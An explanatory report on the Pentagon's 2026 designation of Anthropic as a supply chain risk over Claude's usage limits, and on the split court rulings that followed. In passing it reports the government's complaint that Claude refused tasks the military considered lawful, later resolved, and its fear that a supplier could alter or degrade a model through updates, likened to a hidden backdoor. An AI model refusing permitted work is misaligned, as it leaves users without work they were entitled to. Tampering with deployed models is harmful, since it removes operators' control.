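A dispute over terms of use has tested how broadly the US government can define a supply chain threat. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to using them for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He formally did so four days later, on 3 March 2026, under two laws.

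The Pentagon argues it can't depend on a supplier that might stop a model from doing work the military considers lawful and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the company trains the model and could, in theory, supply altered updates. The government also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

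Anthropic said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the limits. It also argued that the law requires evidence of malicious intent, which the Pentagon did not claim to have found. In their own court filing, 17 former national security officials said the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before completing the required review. They warned that companies might avoid building safeguards if doing so could get them banned.

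Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the designation under one law and called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it under another law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that a supplier's motive doesn't matter and that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design. The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing agreed limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*,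 which appears to copy an ABC News report.

The majority's reading puts very different problems under one label. An enemy hides a backdoor, whereas a buyer can see a supplier's open refusal of certain uses before signing and plan around it. The Pentagon's concern about updates is still real, because any supplier that can change a model remotely could also pass on an intruder's changes. An army can reduce that risk by testing each update and deciding when to install it, without judging the supplier's motives.

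In NSPM-11, a memorandum issued on 5 June, President Trump told national security agencies to use contract clauses to prevent any company or adversary from disabling, degrading or materially modifying their AI, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

For now, the ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors from using it in their defence work, but it does not ban Claude across the federal government. The California ruling doesn't lift these restrictions because they rest on a different law, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing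 Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.
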